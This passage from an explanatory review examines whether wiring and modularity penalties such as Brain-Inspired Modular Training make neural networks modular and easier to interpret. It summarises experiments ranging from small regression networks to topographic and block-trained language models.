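Shi and colleagues also checked whether the subnetworks work on their own by keeping only the weights important for one task. The network still did that task well and did the others less well. High scores are easier to get on this measure because it counts correct bits, and always guessing the more common bit is right at least half the time.

In a more demanding test, Shi and colleagues fed a and the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b). With L1 strengths of 5 and 10, this combination was at least as accurate as the original network, without retraining. Subnetworks from an unpenalized network could also be combined this way, but they were much larger. The penalty thus made the reusable parts smaller and easier to separate, though Shi and colleagues did not test whether people could read an algorithm from the subnetworks' weights.

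## How can a penalty favour modules and short connections when neurons can be reordered?

Shi and colleagues found that a plain L1 penalty can split a network's weights into groups that serve different tasks. But like an L2 penalty, it doesn't change when a layer's neurons are reordered, so the neurons in a group can end up scattered across the layer. A wiring penalty does depend on the order, because it gives every neuron a position and penalises longer connections more heavily.

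### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, introduced Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT) to make networks easier to interpret. BIMT spaces the neurons of each layer evenly along a line of width A and stacks these lines a distance y* apart. A connection between neurons at horizontal positions x and x′ has length

d = |x − x′| + y*.

Training then minimizes

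loss + λ·(Σ d·|w| + Σ y*·|b|),

where the first sum runs over all connections and the second over all biases. If A is zero, every connection has the same length and the wiring cost is an ordinary L1 penalty. Otherwise it is an L1 penalty with a separate strength, λd, for each weight. With A = 2 and y* = 0.1, the values that Liu and colleagues used for fitting formulas, a connection across the full width costs about 21 times as much as a vertical one of the same weight. It survives only if it lowers the loss by correspondingly more.

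Gradient descent alone may fail to shorten the connections. *Growing Brains* (2023), a follow-up study, explains that a network that already performs well would mostly keep its long connections. To move a neuron gradually, training would have to build a copy in the new place while removing the original. In a ReLU network this raises the penalty at first, for the same reason that splitting a neuron in two raises its lowest L1 penalty.

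BIMT therefore also swaps neurons directly. At regular intervals, usually every 200 training steps, it does the following in each layer:

1. give each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights;
2. select the k neurons with the highest scores (k was 6 or 30 in the experiments);
3. for each of these, find the swap within the layer that would lower the wiring cost most, and make it if the cost falls.

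These swaps leave the function unchanged because of permutation symmetry. Trying every ordering is infeasible because a layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. With n neurons in each of L layers, BIMT compares only about nkL swaps, or 9,000 for three layers of 100 neurons and k = 30. This is still too slow to repeat at every step.

Transformers allow fewer swaps. All layers connected to the residual stream must share one ordering of its channels. Neurons in an attention head can be swapped only with others in that head, although whole heads in the same layer can be swapped.

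### Relabelling and real change

A network can compute y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂) with two hidden neurons and four connections of weight 1. Suppose x₁ and y₁ are at horizontal position 0, x₂ and y₂ are at position 1, and adjacent layers are a distance of 1 apart. If the hidden neuron for x₁ is at position 1 and the one for x₂ is at position 0, every connection has length 2 and the wiring cost is 8. Swapping the two hidden neurons makes every connection vertical and cuts the wiring cost to 4. The L1 penalty is 4 before and after the swap, and the network computes the same function.

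A network that mixes its inputs, y₁ = y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), has one active hidden neuron and again four connections of weight 1, so its L1 penalty is also 4. Its wiring cost is 6 whether the neuron sits at position 0 or 1. The first network, which keeps its inputs separate, has a wiring cost of 4 in its better layout, so the wiring cost favours it by 2. Its earlier cost of 8 was due to a poor layout, not to the function it computes.

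Part of any fall in wiring cost during training may likewise come only from reordering neurons. The lowest wiring cost over all orderings, and over any rescalings the activation allows, is what restricts the network.

This lowest penalty also depends on the positions of the inputs and outputs. The network y₁ = ReLU(x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₁) keeps its inputs just as separate, but its penalty is at least 6 because each signal must cross from one side to the other. BIMT avoids this by letting inputs and outputs swap places too, unless their order carries information, as it does for the pixels of an image.

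Finding the best ordering is easy for one hidden layer between fixed inputs and outputs. The penalty for putting a neuron in a given place does not depend on where the other hidden neurons are, so this is an assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve exactly. With several hidden layers, the best place for a neuron depends on the positions of neurons that can also move. The task then resembles the minimum linear arrangement problem, where the nodes of a graph must be ordered along a line to minimize the total length of its links. *Graphical House Allocation* (2023) notes that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it. It remains NP-hard when links run only between two groups of nodes, as they do between two layers. The known general lower bounds on the total length are also trivial. So when BIMT finds no more useful swaps, there may be no practical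 way to tell how much shorter the connections could be.

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) puts a network's wiring cost in context by measuring where it lies between the lowest and highest values that rewiring could produce. But rewiring can change the function the network computes, so the comparison would have to use only reorderings of the same network to isolate the effect of relabelling.

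### What distances and swaps each contribute

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of BIMT on a small regression problem, in which a network with two hidden layers learned x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four inputs.

| Training | Resulting network |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty | fairly sparse, but not modular |
| L1 penalty with distances | reasonably interpretable, with some long connections left |
| L1 penalty with swaps | reasonably interpretable |
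| L1 penalty with distances and swaps (BIMT) | the simplest, with two parallel modules |

BIMT's test loss was slightly higher than with no penalty, but lower than with the L1 penalty alone. The descriptions in the table are visual judgements of a single task.

In the third row (L1 with swaps), the loss doesn't include distances, so training works the same way for every ordering of the neurons, and swaps cannot affect what the network learns. (This is exact if the swaps also exchange the running averages that Adam keeps for each weight.) The result is therefore an L1-trained network in a better layout, and the swaps only made its existing structure visible.

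A pruning test supports this. Liu and colleagues removed the smallest weights from each network and measured the test loss. The two networks trained with distances in the penalty had the lowest loss for a given number of remaining weights. Including distances had changed the weights themselves, and this advantage did not require swapping neurons.

Liu and colleagues added a comparison to the published version of the paper using Newman's modularity, which divides a network into groups and compares the number of connections inside the groups with the number expected by chance. Averaged over five random seeds, networks trained with BIMT scored higher on every test problem than networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty. Reordering neurons cannot raise this score, so BIMT did more than rearrange them. The comparison does not separate the effect of the distance-based penalty from that of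 the neuron swaps.

### Performance and the circuits that appeared

Liu and colleagues report that BIMT cost little or no performance:

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with independent parts | loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared features | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Formula built in stages | loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Two interlocking half-moons | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
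| Addition modulo 59 | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations of four objects | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Linear regression from examples in the prompt (transformer) | loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

That is fair for the accuracies, although the digit network made a third more errors. The loss rose about eightfold on one formula task and about elevenfold on another, but remained small on both.

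In return, the wiring often matched the structure of the task. For y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³, the network split into two separate parts, one for each pair of inputs. For √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), one layer had a single active neuron, whose activity closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

The network for addition modulo 59 had three parallel modules, and removing one lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The modules more likely supply partial answers that the network has to combine than separate votes on the full answer. Liu and colleagues compare them to majority voting, but a majority vote among three good voters should still be accurate after losing one. The details of the wiring also depended on chance. Changing the starting weights by random amounts of about one millionth left the modules mostly in the same positions but considerably altered the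 connections from the second hidden layer to the output.

### Rescaling and normalization still apply

In a ReLU network, rescaling can lower a wiring cost much as it lowers an L1 penalty. Let P be the sum of d·|w| over a neuron's incoming connections and Q the same sum over its outgoing ones. Leaving out the bias, rescaling by c changes the neuron's cost to cP + Q/c, and the lowest value is

2√(P·Q).

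The best position for a neuron can therefore depend on its scale. We can place the example neuron 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) in a network where x₁ and the output are at position 0, x₂ is at position 1, and the layers are again a distance of 1 apart.

| Position of the neuron | P | Q | Cost as written | Lowest cost after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 4 |

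With its original weights, the neuron has a lower penalty at position 1, next to the input with the larger weight. After the best rescaling, it has a lower penalty at position 0, below the output. A swap that lowers the current penalty can therefore move a neuron away from its best position. The importance score also depends on scale, and falls from 7.2 to 2.4 when we rescale the neuron by 0.2. Rescaling each neuron to minimise its penalty before choosing swaps would avoid both problems, but the fully connected networks of Liu and colleagues use SiLU, for which rescaling only approximately preserves the network's function.

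When normalization makes weights scale-invariant, their wiring cost, like an L1 penalty, can come arbitrarily close to zero however long the connections are.

During training, the wiring cost can still change the direction of such weights. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (1, 1) from connections of length 1 and 2. The gradient of the wiring cost is (1, 2), and its component perpendicular to the weights is (−0.5, 0.5). In gradient descent, this component enlarges the weight on the short connection and shrinks the one on the long connection. An L1 penalty has no perpendicular component when the two weights are equal. As with L1, though, the wiring cost's effect on direction weakens relative to the loss gradient as the weights shrink under plain gradient descent. Liu and colleagues did not test BIMT with layer normalization, which they removed from their two-layer transformer because they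 considered it at odds with sparsity.

### Is permutation symmetry why artificial networks lack modules?

A penalty that doesn't depend on the order of neurons can still favour modules. A module is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest, and reordering the layer doesn't change those connections. Liu and colleagues conjecture that brains are modular and artificial networks are not because the loss and the usual penalties don't depend on the order of neurons, whereas long connections are a disadvantage in a brain. Permutation symmetry explains why training doesn't tend to put related neurons side by side, but it doesn't explain a lack of modules.

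A trained network can contain modules that are hidden by the order of its neurons. *KAN 2.0* (2024) applies the swapping method to trained networks. Because swapping only relabels neurons, it can reveal existing modules but not create new ones. In an ordinary fully connected network trained to compare five separate pairs of bits, the swaps made modules visible. In another, trained to take a majority vote among three majority votes, the overall structure remained unclear after swapping.

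Earlier experiments with simulated evolution are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained certain patterns. Some runs selected only for performance, and others also for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Before computing this cost, Clune and colleagues moved the hidden neurons to the positions that minimized it, so relabelling could not lower it. This is practical with squared lengths because a neuron's best position is the average position of the neurons it connects to.

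The connection cost raised the median modularity from 0.18 to 0.42. The best division into two modules separated the left inputs from the right ones in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. When Clune and colleagues replaced the cost with a plain count of connections, which ignores positions and order, modularity was still significantly higher than with selection for performance alone. These networks therefore did not need a penalty that breaks permutation symmetry to become modular. However, they were tiny and changed by random mutation instead of gradient descent.

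### When an L2 penalty favours modules

Even L2 penalties can favour modules. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer of neurons that encodes several quantities, called sources. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant and cannot be negative, and a linear readout must recover the sources exactly. The best code minimizes the average squared activity plus λ times the sum of squared weights. A code is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

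With two sources, a modular code uses one neuron to encode s₁ and another to encode s₂, while a mixed code uses them to encode (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Each neuron adds the smallest constant that keeps its activity from going negative. The table compares the average squared activity of the two codes, summed over both neurons.

| Values of (s₁, s₂) in the data | Modular code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
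| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

In the first dataset, both sources can reach their lowest values together, so a mixed neuron needs a large constant. In the second, they never do, and mixing saves activity. Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact condition for when the best code is modular, which applies to any dataset. Roughly, the code is modular if the data extend far enough into the corners of the range. This holds whenever every combination of extreme values occurs, even if the sources are correlated.

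The L2 penalty on activity, together with the ban on negative activity, decides between the two codes, and the condition does not depend on λ. The L2 penalty on the weights favours encoding the sources in perpendicular directions, but both codes do this, and their squared weights add up to the same total. The theorem therefore shows that penalties which ignore the order of neurons can produce modules, but it does not show that ordinary weight decay does.

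The proof covers linear codes, but Dorrell and colleagues saw similar behaviour in ReLU networks. They trained one such network to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. Separate neurons encoded the two answers only with L2 penalties on activity and weights. Removing corner combinations of region and position from the data made the neurons mix the answers, but removing diagonal combinations did not.

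Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, reach a similar conclusion about weights. Their networks learned four unrelated functions, each of a different input. Adding noise of constant size to the neurons during training did not produce modules. They show that, in a network with one hidden layer, this noise has the same effect as an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. Noise that grew with a neuron's activity did produce modules, and so did a penalty derived from it that multiplies each squared outgoing weight by a power of the neuron's activity. Reordering the neurons does not change this penalty either. If the power is 2, rescaling does not change it, because the activity grows by the same factor by which the outgoing weight shrinks. Modules appeared only with enough training data, and the amount needed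 grew exponentially with the number of separate functions.

Rotation may therefore be the symmetry that matters most for whether modules exist, because it turns separate signals into mixtures, as in the mixed code above. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, distinguish between rotation and permutation symmetry in brains. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, which breaks rotation symmetry and can lead neurons to specialize. The pressure to keep connections short breaks permutation symmetry and places similar neurons near each other.

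### Measuring modules without positions

Graph-clustering measures can detect modules however the neurons are ordered. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treat neurons as the nodes of a graph and the absolute weights as the strengths of its links. They use an algorithm to split the neurons into 12 groups. For each group, they divide the total strength of the links that leave it by the total strength of all links attached to its neurons. They add these ratios to get the normalized cut, which is lower when the clusters are clearer. They also compute it after randomly shuffling the weights within each layer, to test whether the arrangement of the weights matters.

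The table gives average normalized cuts, with the averages for shuffled weights in brackets.

| Penalty | Fully connected, digits | Convolutional, digits | Fully connected, polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.02 (10.17) | 10.69 (10.67) | 9.81 (10.19) |
| L1 | 9.06 (6.50) | 10.31 (5.30) | 9.21 (9.28) |
| L2 | 9.64 (9.39) | 8.05 (10.25) | 8.12 (9.87) |

Without a penalty, the fully connected networks trained on digits had clearer clusters than all 50 shuffled versions in every run, but the difference was small. About 83.5% of link strength left its group in the trained networks, compared with about 84.7% after shuffling. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that ordinary training produces little modularity. The effects of the L1 and L2 penalties were inconsistent. Networks trained with L2 had much clearer clusters than chance in two of the three settings, while L1 made the digit networks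 far less clustered than their shuffled versions.

Filan and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that rewards clusters directly and doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. It uses eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the network's graph, which are small when the graph is easy to divide. In small digit classifiers with 90% of their weights pruned, the penalty lowered the normalized cut from 7.11 to 5.51. Seven of ten networks then had clearer clusters than all their shuffled versions, compared with four of ten without the penalty. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty also lowered the normalized cut, but shuffling the weights lowered it further, so the apparent clusters came mainly from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement.

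Such a penalty ignores the order of neurons but is still affected by rescaling them. Filan and colleagues point out that rescaling neurons in a ReLU network can bring more of its weights close to zero, which lowers the penalty without making the network more modular. They therefore rescaled each hidden neuron after every gradient step so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias had length √2.

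## Are the modules produced by wiring penalties real, and do they appear in larger networks?

A wiring penalty can produce groups of neurons that stand out in a diagram, but the groups need not compute different functions. For example, two groups with no connections between them could both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with the output adding their results. The weights would then split perfectly into two modules that compute the same function. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that modular connections do not in general guarantee specialized modules in the small artificial networks they tested.

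Researchers can test whether modules have separate functions by disabling one and seeing which abilities the network loses. They can also group the neurons once by their connections and once by their activity, and compare the two groupings. A third test is to run an automated search for the circuit behind one task and see whether it finds a smaller or more accurate circuit in a modular network. All these tests need a comparison with networks trained with a plain L1 penalty, because sparsity alone can split a network into groups.

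### Disabling modules in a navigation network

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to move through grids by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). In one task, the network had to reach the correct one of two keys. In the other two, one of which was three-dimensional, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles.

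They adapted BIMT's wiring cost and neuron swaps, and charged each connection

log((d − 0.95)·|w| + 1),

where the distance d runs from 1 to √2. For small weights, the longest connection therefore costs about nine times as much as a vertical one. The logarithm also makes one large weight cheaper than two weights of half the size, which favours sparsity more strongly than L1 does. After most of the training, they removed the smallest weights and continued without the penalty.

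The networks split into modules that each handled movement along one axis. Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50, then watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. Disabling one module in the three-dimensional task cut forward and backward moves by 83%, and disabling one in a key-finding network cut up and down moves by 95%. In a key-finding network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module cut moves along its axis by 91%, but the reduction for the other module was only 42%.

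Part of this result is unsurprising, because the modules lead to the outputs for their own moves, and large negative weights should suppress those moves. The behavior of the remaining modules is better evidence that the modules work separately. In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module made the agent succeed less often but did not raise the share of its moves that ended in failure, so the remaining modules could still make sensible decisions.

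At the penalty strength where the modules first appeared, the average return (here also the success rate) fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the key task. The final networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters.

The same method also helped to expose a fault in a network that played the video game Pong, though earlier work had already found it. The sparse network kept strong connections to the position of the opponent's paddle, so the agent depended on how that opponent moved. Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the inputs and retrained the network, which then played only slightly worse. The Pong network contained a single module, so the fault became visible through sparsity rather than modularity.

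### How much does distance add to sparsity?

Soligo and colleagues also trained networks without distances in the penalty, without swaps, or without either. They compared them at similar levels of return, which makes this one of the fairest tests of what distance adds. They used two scores:

- isolation, the share of a module's total connection strength that stays inside the module;
- alignment, the agreement between groups found from the weights and groups found from correlated activity.

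Both distances and swaps raised isolation, but less so as the penalty grew stronger, probably because a very sparse network has separate pathways regardless of where its neurons are placed. Only distances raised alignment, and this effect grew with the penalty. Distances therefore brought the wiring closer to the pattern of activity as well as making the network diagram neater. At a given return, distances also made networks less sparse, but swaps offset this.

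These scores are somewhat inflated because the algorithm that finds the modules merges groups to maximize the sum of isolation and alignment. Soligo and colleagues also report disabling modules only in networks trained with the full method, so modules from a plain sparsity penalty might have passed that test too.

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit-search test on small classifiers of handwritten digits. To find the neurons that detect closed circles, Nainani fed the network a 3, replaced one neuron's activity with its activity for an 8, and measured how far the output moved toward the output for an 8. The neurons with the largest effects in each layer formed the circuit. Nainani also searched for neurons that detect straight lines.

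The table shows the gap between the outputs of the circuit and the full network (lower is better), and the share of connections left in the circuit.

| Training | Circles: gap | Circles: connections | Lines: gap | Lines: connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 13.7% | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 4.5% | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.4% |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 3.7% | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 4.2% |
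| L1 with distances | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.8% | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.9% |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.4% | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement in the gap came from L1 alone. BIMT clearly improved on L1 for circles but hardly at all for lines. The margins of error come from resampling the images and leave out the variation between training runs, because Nainani trained only one network of each kind. The second and third rows give some idea of that variation. Swaps without distances only relabel neurons, so the networks in those rows were trained in nearly the same way, yet their gaps differ by 0.39 and 0.31, much more than BIMT's advantage of 0.05 over L1 for lines.

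The scale of the outputs may also distort the comparison with the unpenalized network. Nainani measured the gap in logits without dividing by the logits' size. A weight penalty tends to shrink the logits, which also shrinks the gap.

BIMT circuits had about a third as many connections as L1 circuits, a larger difference than the one between the two L1 runs. But Nainani used the default settings for each method and did not match the networks for sparsity, so a stronger plain L1 penalty might have produced equally small circuits. The search was only 0.6% faster for circles and 1.8% faster for lines, while training with swaps took almost 1.5 times as much memory. Nainani concludes that BIMT significantly improves circuit discovery, but that claim is too strong given a single network of each kind and such small savings in time.

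### What shuffled positions can show

*Growing Brains* applied BIMT to a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden activity back into itself at each time step. The network had 400 hidden neurons on a square grid and learned 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. After training, most of its performance depended on about 100 neurons. The study grouped these neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. It then tested whether members of a group lay close together by counting the neurons with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours and measuring how far each group spread. As a control, it shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times.

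The BIMT network had far fewer isolated neurons and tighter groups than its shuffled versions. Networks trained with L1 or no penalty looked like their own shuffled versions, as permutation symmetry guarantees. The control therefore shows that BIMT places neurons with similar jobs together, but not that it makes their jobs more separate. Earlier work had found groups of neurons with similar jobs in ordinary recurrent networks. A harder comparison would train a network with L1, rearrange its neurons afterwards to shorten the connections, and then measure the groups.

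*Growing Brains* also compared sparsity at a given error. Sparsity does not depend on the layout if it is measured by counting active neurons. With the neurons on a square grid, BIMT produced sparser networks than L1 at the same error. The two were about equal with the neurons on a line or with a harder set of 84 tasks. Penalizing distance therefore made the layout readable with little loss of sparsity or accuracy, but it did not reliably make the network simpler.

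Shuffling is a more informative test when the positions belong to the inputs, because the data fix their order. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, connected each neuron in a speech classifier to neighbouring sound frequencies. This gave higher accuracy than the same number of random connections, and scrambling the frequencies removed the gain. A network with all input connections and an L1 penalty recovered only part of the gain. The gain shrank as individual neurons became more powerful, and on the speech task it eventually disappeared. The experiment is evidence that input positions can be useful, but it does not test a wiring penalty because the connections were fixed in advance.

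### Positions taken from a brain, and positions learned in training

Achterberg and colleagues (2023) placed the neurons of a recurrent network on a three-dimensional grid. They multiplied each weight's L1 penalty by the distance between the two neurons it connects and by their communicability, which measures how easily signals can pass between them along routes of any length. The resulting networks were sparse and modular, with dense local clusters joined by short routes, a pattern known as small-world wiring.

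*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) tested this recipe against plain L1, and also replaced the grid with the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. The networks had 312 hidden neurons. The table gives average accuracy over 20 runs for networks that started from random weights.

| What multiplies the L1 penalty | Choosing a direction | Judging noisy evidence | Respond or withhold |
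|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain L1) | 62.5% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Grid distances | 62.8% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Grid distances and communicability | 62.4% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Real distances | 78.7% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Real distances and communicability | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |

Chance performance on the last two tasks is 50%. Distances on an artificial grid gave no benefit over plain L1. The network with grid distances and communicability failed to learn two of the three tasks but still developed small-world wiring, so a penalty can evidently produce brain-like wiring even in a network that performs poorly.

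Real positions helped, but probably not because each neuron had its correct place. These networks started from random weights, so shuffling the real positions among the neurons would only have relabelled them. The gain must come from the overall set of distances or from the strength of the penalty. All versions used the same λ, but multiplying by distances and communicability changes the total penalty, so some versions may have learned more because their penalty was weaker. The plain L1 network's failure on two easy tasks fits this.

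Starting weights based on the recorded activity of the mouse's neurons increased accuracy more. With these weights and a term that matched the network's communicability to the mouse's, accuracies were 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1% with real positions and 96.3%, 86.2% and 92.7% with a grid, but the margins of error overlap on every task. Permuting the starting weights so that they no longer matched the positions also made no significant difference. The most accurate version was only weakly modular, so the networks did not need modules to do well.

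In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, training moves the neurons. If distance were only penalized, all the neurons would drift together and distances would stop mattering. The study therefore makes signals take longer to travel between distant neurons, which is useful in tasks that depend on timing. Its networks, which had 128 hidden neurons that communicated through brief pulses, learned to recognize spoken digits.

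This study controlled the strength of the penalty better than most. It divided distances by their average, which kept the distance-weighted penalty comparable to plain L1. Over 20 random seeds, modularity kept rising as the distance-weighted penalty grew stronger, whereas under plain L1 it peaked at a weaker penalty. But plain L1 produced more clustering, meaning more triangles of strongly connected neurons, so whether distance made the network more modular depends on the measure. At the strongest setting, the plain L1 networks also no longer needed their recurrent connections, so the modularity of those connections is weak evidence of how the networks worked.

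A neuron's input weights predicted its position well, especially under a strong distance-weighted penalty, and inputs for similar sound frequencies connected to neighbouring neurons. According to the study, it remains unclear what the clusters do.

### Training language models for separate blocks

Researchers can also reward separate blocks of weights directly, without giving neurons positions. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, assigned the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix to four equal groups and rewarded

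C = (sum of squared weights within groups)/(sum of all squared weights).

C is 1 when no connection crosses between groups and about 0.25 for random weights. The groups were assigned arbitrarily, and a more careful choice gave no lasting benefit. Permutation symmetry makes this result plausible, since hidden neurons have no particular function before training and any of them can go in any group.

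Multiplying the whole matrix by a number leaves C unchanged, but rescaling a single ReLU neuron can change it. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 3 inside its group and 1 outside, and another has a weight of 1 inside and 1 outside. Then C = 10/12 ≈ 0.83. Rescaling the second neuron by 0.1 raises C to 0.90. Such rescaling could account for a small part of any gain in C.

Ordinary training produced little separation. When Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find the best two groups in an image classifier, C was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random groups. Training for C produced much more separation, and a one-layer transformer trained this way solved modular addition completely with almost no connections between groups. Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned the language models GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, and a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry problems.

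They then ran a model with only one group active, to test whether that group is sufficient for a task, and with only that group switched off, to test whether it is necessary.

| Model | Groups in the block-trained model | Groups in the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | specialized in certain classes | also specialized |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | usually could not solve an example alone | the same |
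| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | hardly any specialization | the same |

Comparison with the ordinary model shows that block training does not create specialists, at least at the level of classes and problem types. In the image classifier, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and without the ordinary model as a control, this would look like strong evidence that block training does create them. In the chemistry tests, the ordinary Gemma model also performed better than the block-trained one.

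Block training did make circuits smaller in the image classifier, so there is less to search through and read. This is a more modest benefit than modules with separate jobs would provide. The claims have also become more modest. An earlier paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) stated the benefit in its title, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, but Golechha withdrew the paper in July 2025.

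The transformer's design may partly explain the failure in language models. Golechha and colleagues separated only the feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 and Pythia, so attention and the residual stream could still mix information from all the groups between feed-forward blocks.

### Topographic language models

Topographic models give units positions and encourage neighbours to respond to similar inputs. Most constrain activity instead of penalizing connections, on the theory that neighbours with similar activity need fewer long connections.

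Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a language model of about the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 transformer blocks, on 10 billion tokens. They arranged the 784 outputs of each attention and feed-forward layer on a 28-by-28 grid and added the penalty

½·(1 − corr(r, d)),

where r lists how strongly the activities of each pair of units correlate, and d lists the inverse distances between them. The penalty is lowest when close pairs have the most similar activity. To save computation, they evaluated it on five small neighbourhoods per layer at each step.

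Rescaling cannot lower this penalty, because it depends on correlations, which do not change when a unit's activity doubles. Relabelling cannot lower it much either, because any reordering of the residual stream's channels applies to every layer, and each layer arranges those channels on the grid in its own random way. Rathi and colleagues chose random arrangements because the model otherwise lowered the penalty by copying one spatial pattern from layer to layer.

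The topographic model developed clusters that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words, and others that preferred verbs or nouns. An identical model without the spatial penalty showed only limited clustering. The topographic model's loss on new text was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the model without the penalty, which means about 11% higher perplexity. It scored slightly lower on BLiMP, a grammar test, and equally well on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Forcing neighbouring units to respond alike makes them partly redundant, which may account for the higher loss.

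Two related projects report smaller losses in performance. *Topoformer* (2025) limits each unit in the attention layers to local connections and scales this design to a BERT model, which learns by filling in missing words, without a significant loss. *TopoNets* (2025) adds a spatial penalty to image classifiers and language models, including the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. Its models outperform earlier topographic ones and are mostly more strongly organized than *Topoformer*.

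So far, wiring penalties help interpretability by making related units easier to locate. Someone who finds one verb-selective unit in a model trained this way can look for others near it. But a cluster of units that respond to verbs may not be the only part of the model that processes verbs, and it may also do other work. Finding out what the model uses the cluster for requires disabling it, because correlated activity shows only what the cluster responds to.

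### The largest networks

The strictest test of whether a wiring penalty has helped interpretation is whether disabling a module changes behaviour in the way the wiring suggests. The largest networks to pass it are the navigation networks of Soligo and colleagues, which have only 64 hidden neurons. If a readable map of related neurons is enough, the largest is the 400-neuron recurrent network of *Growing Brains*, which has about 188,000 weights, less than a six-hundredth of the size of GPT-Neo.

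None of these studies put a distance-based penalty on the weights of a full-sized language model, so the method is untested there. Liu and colleagues tried BIMT only on a very small transformer, and Nainani lists transformers as future work. The methods that were applied to language models omitted either the spatial positions or the direct penalty on connections. Block training produced no extra specialization in models from GPT-2 to Gemma, and topographic training organized the models' activity but made their predictions somewhat worse. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, which have no spatial positions, are still the better evidence that people can read circuits in a language model.
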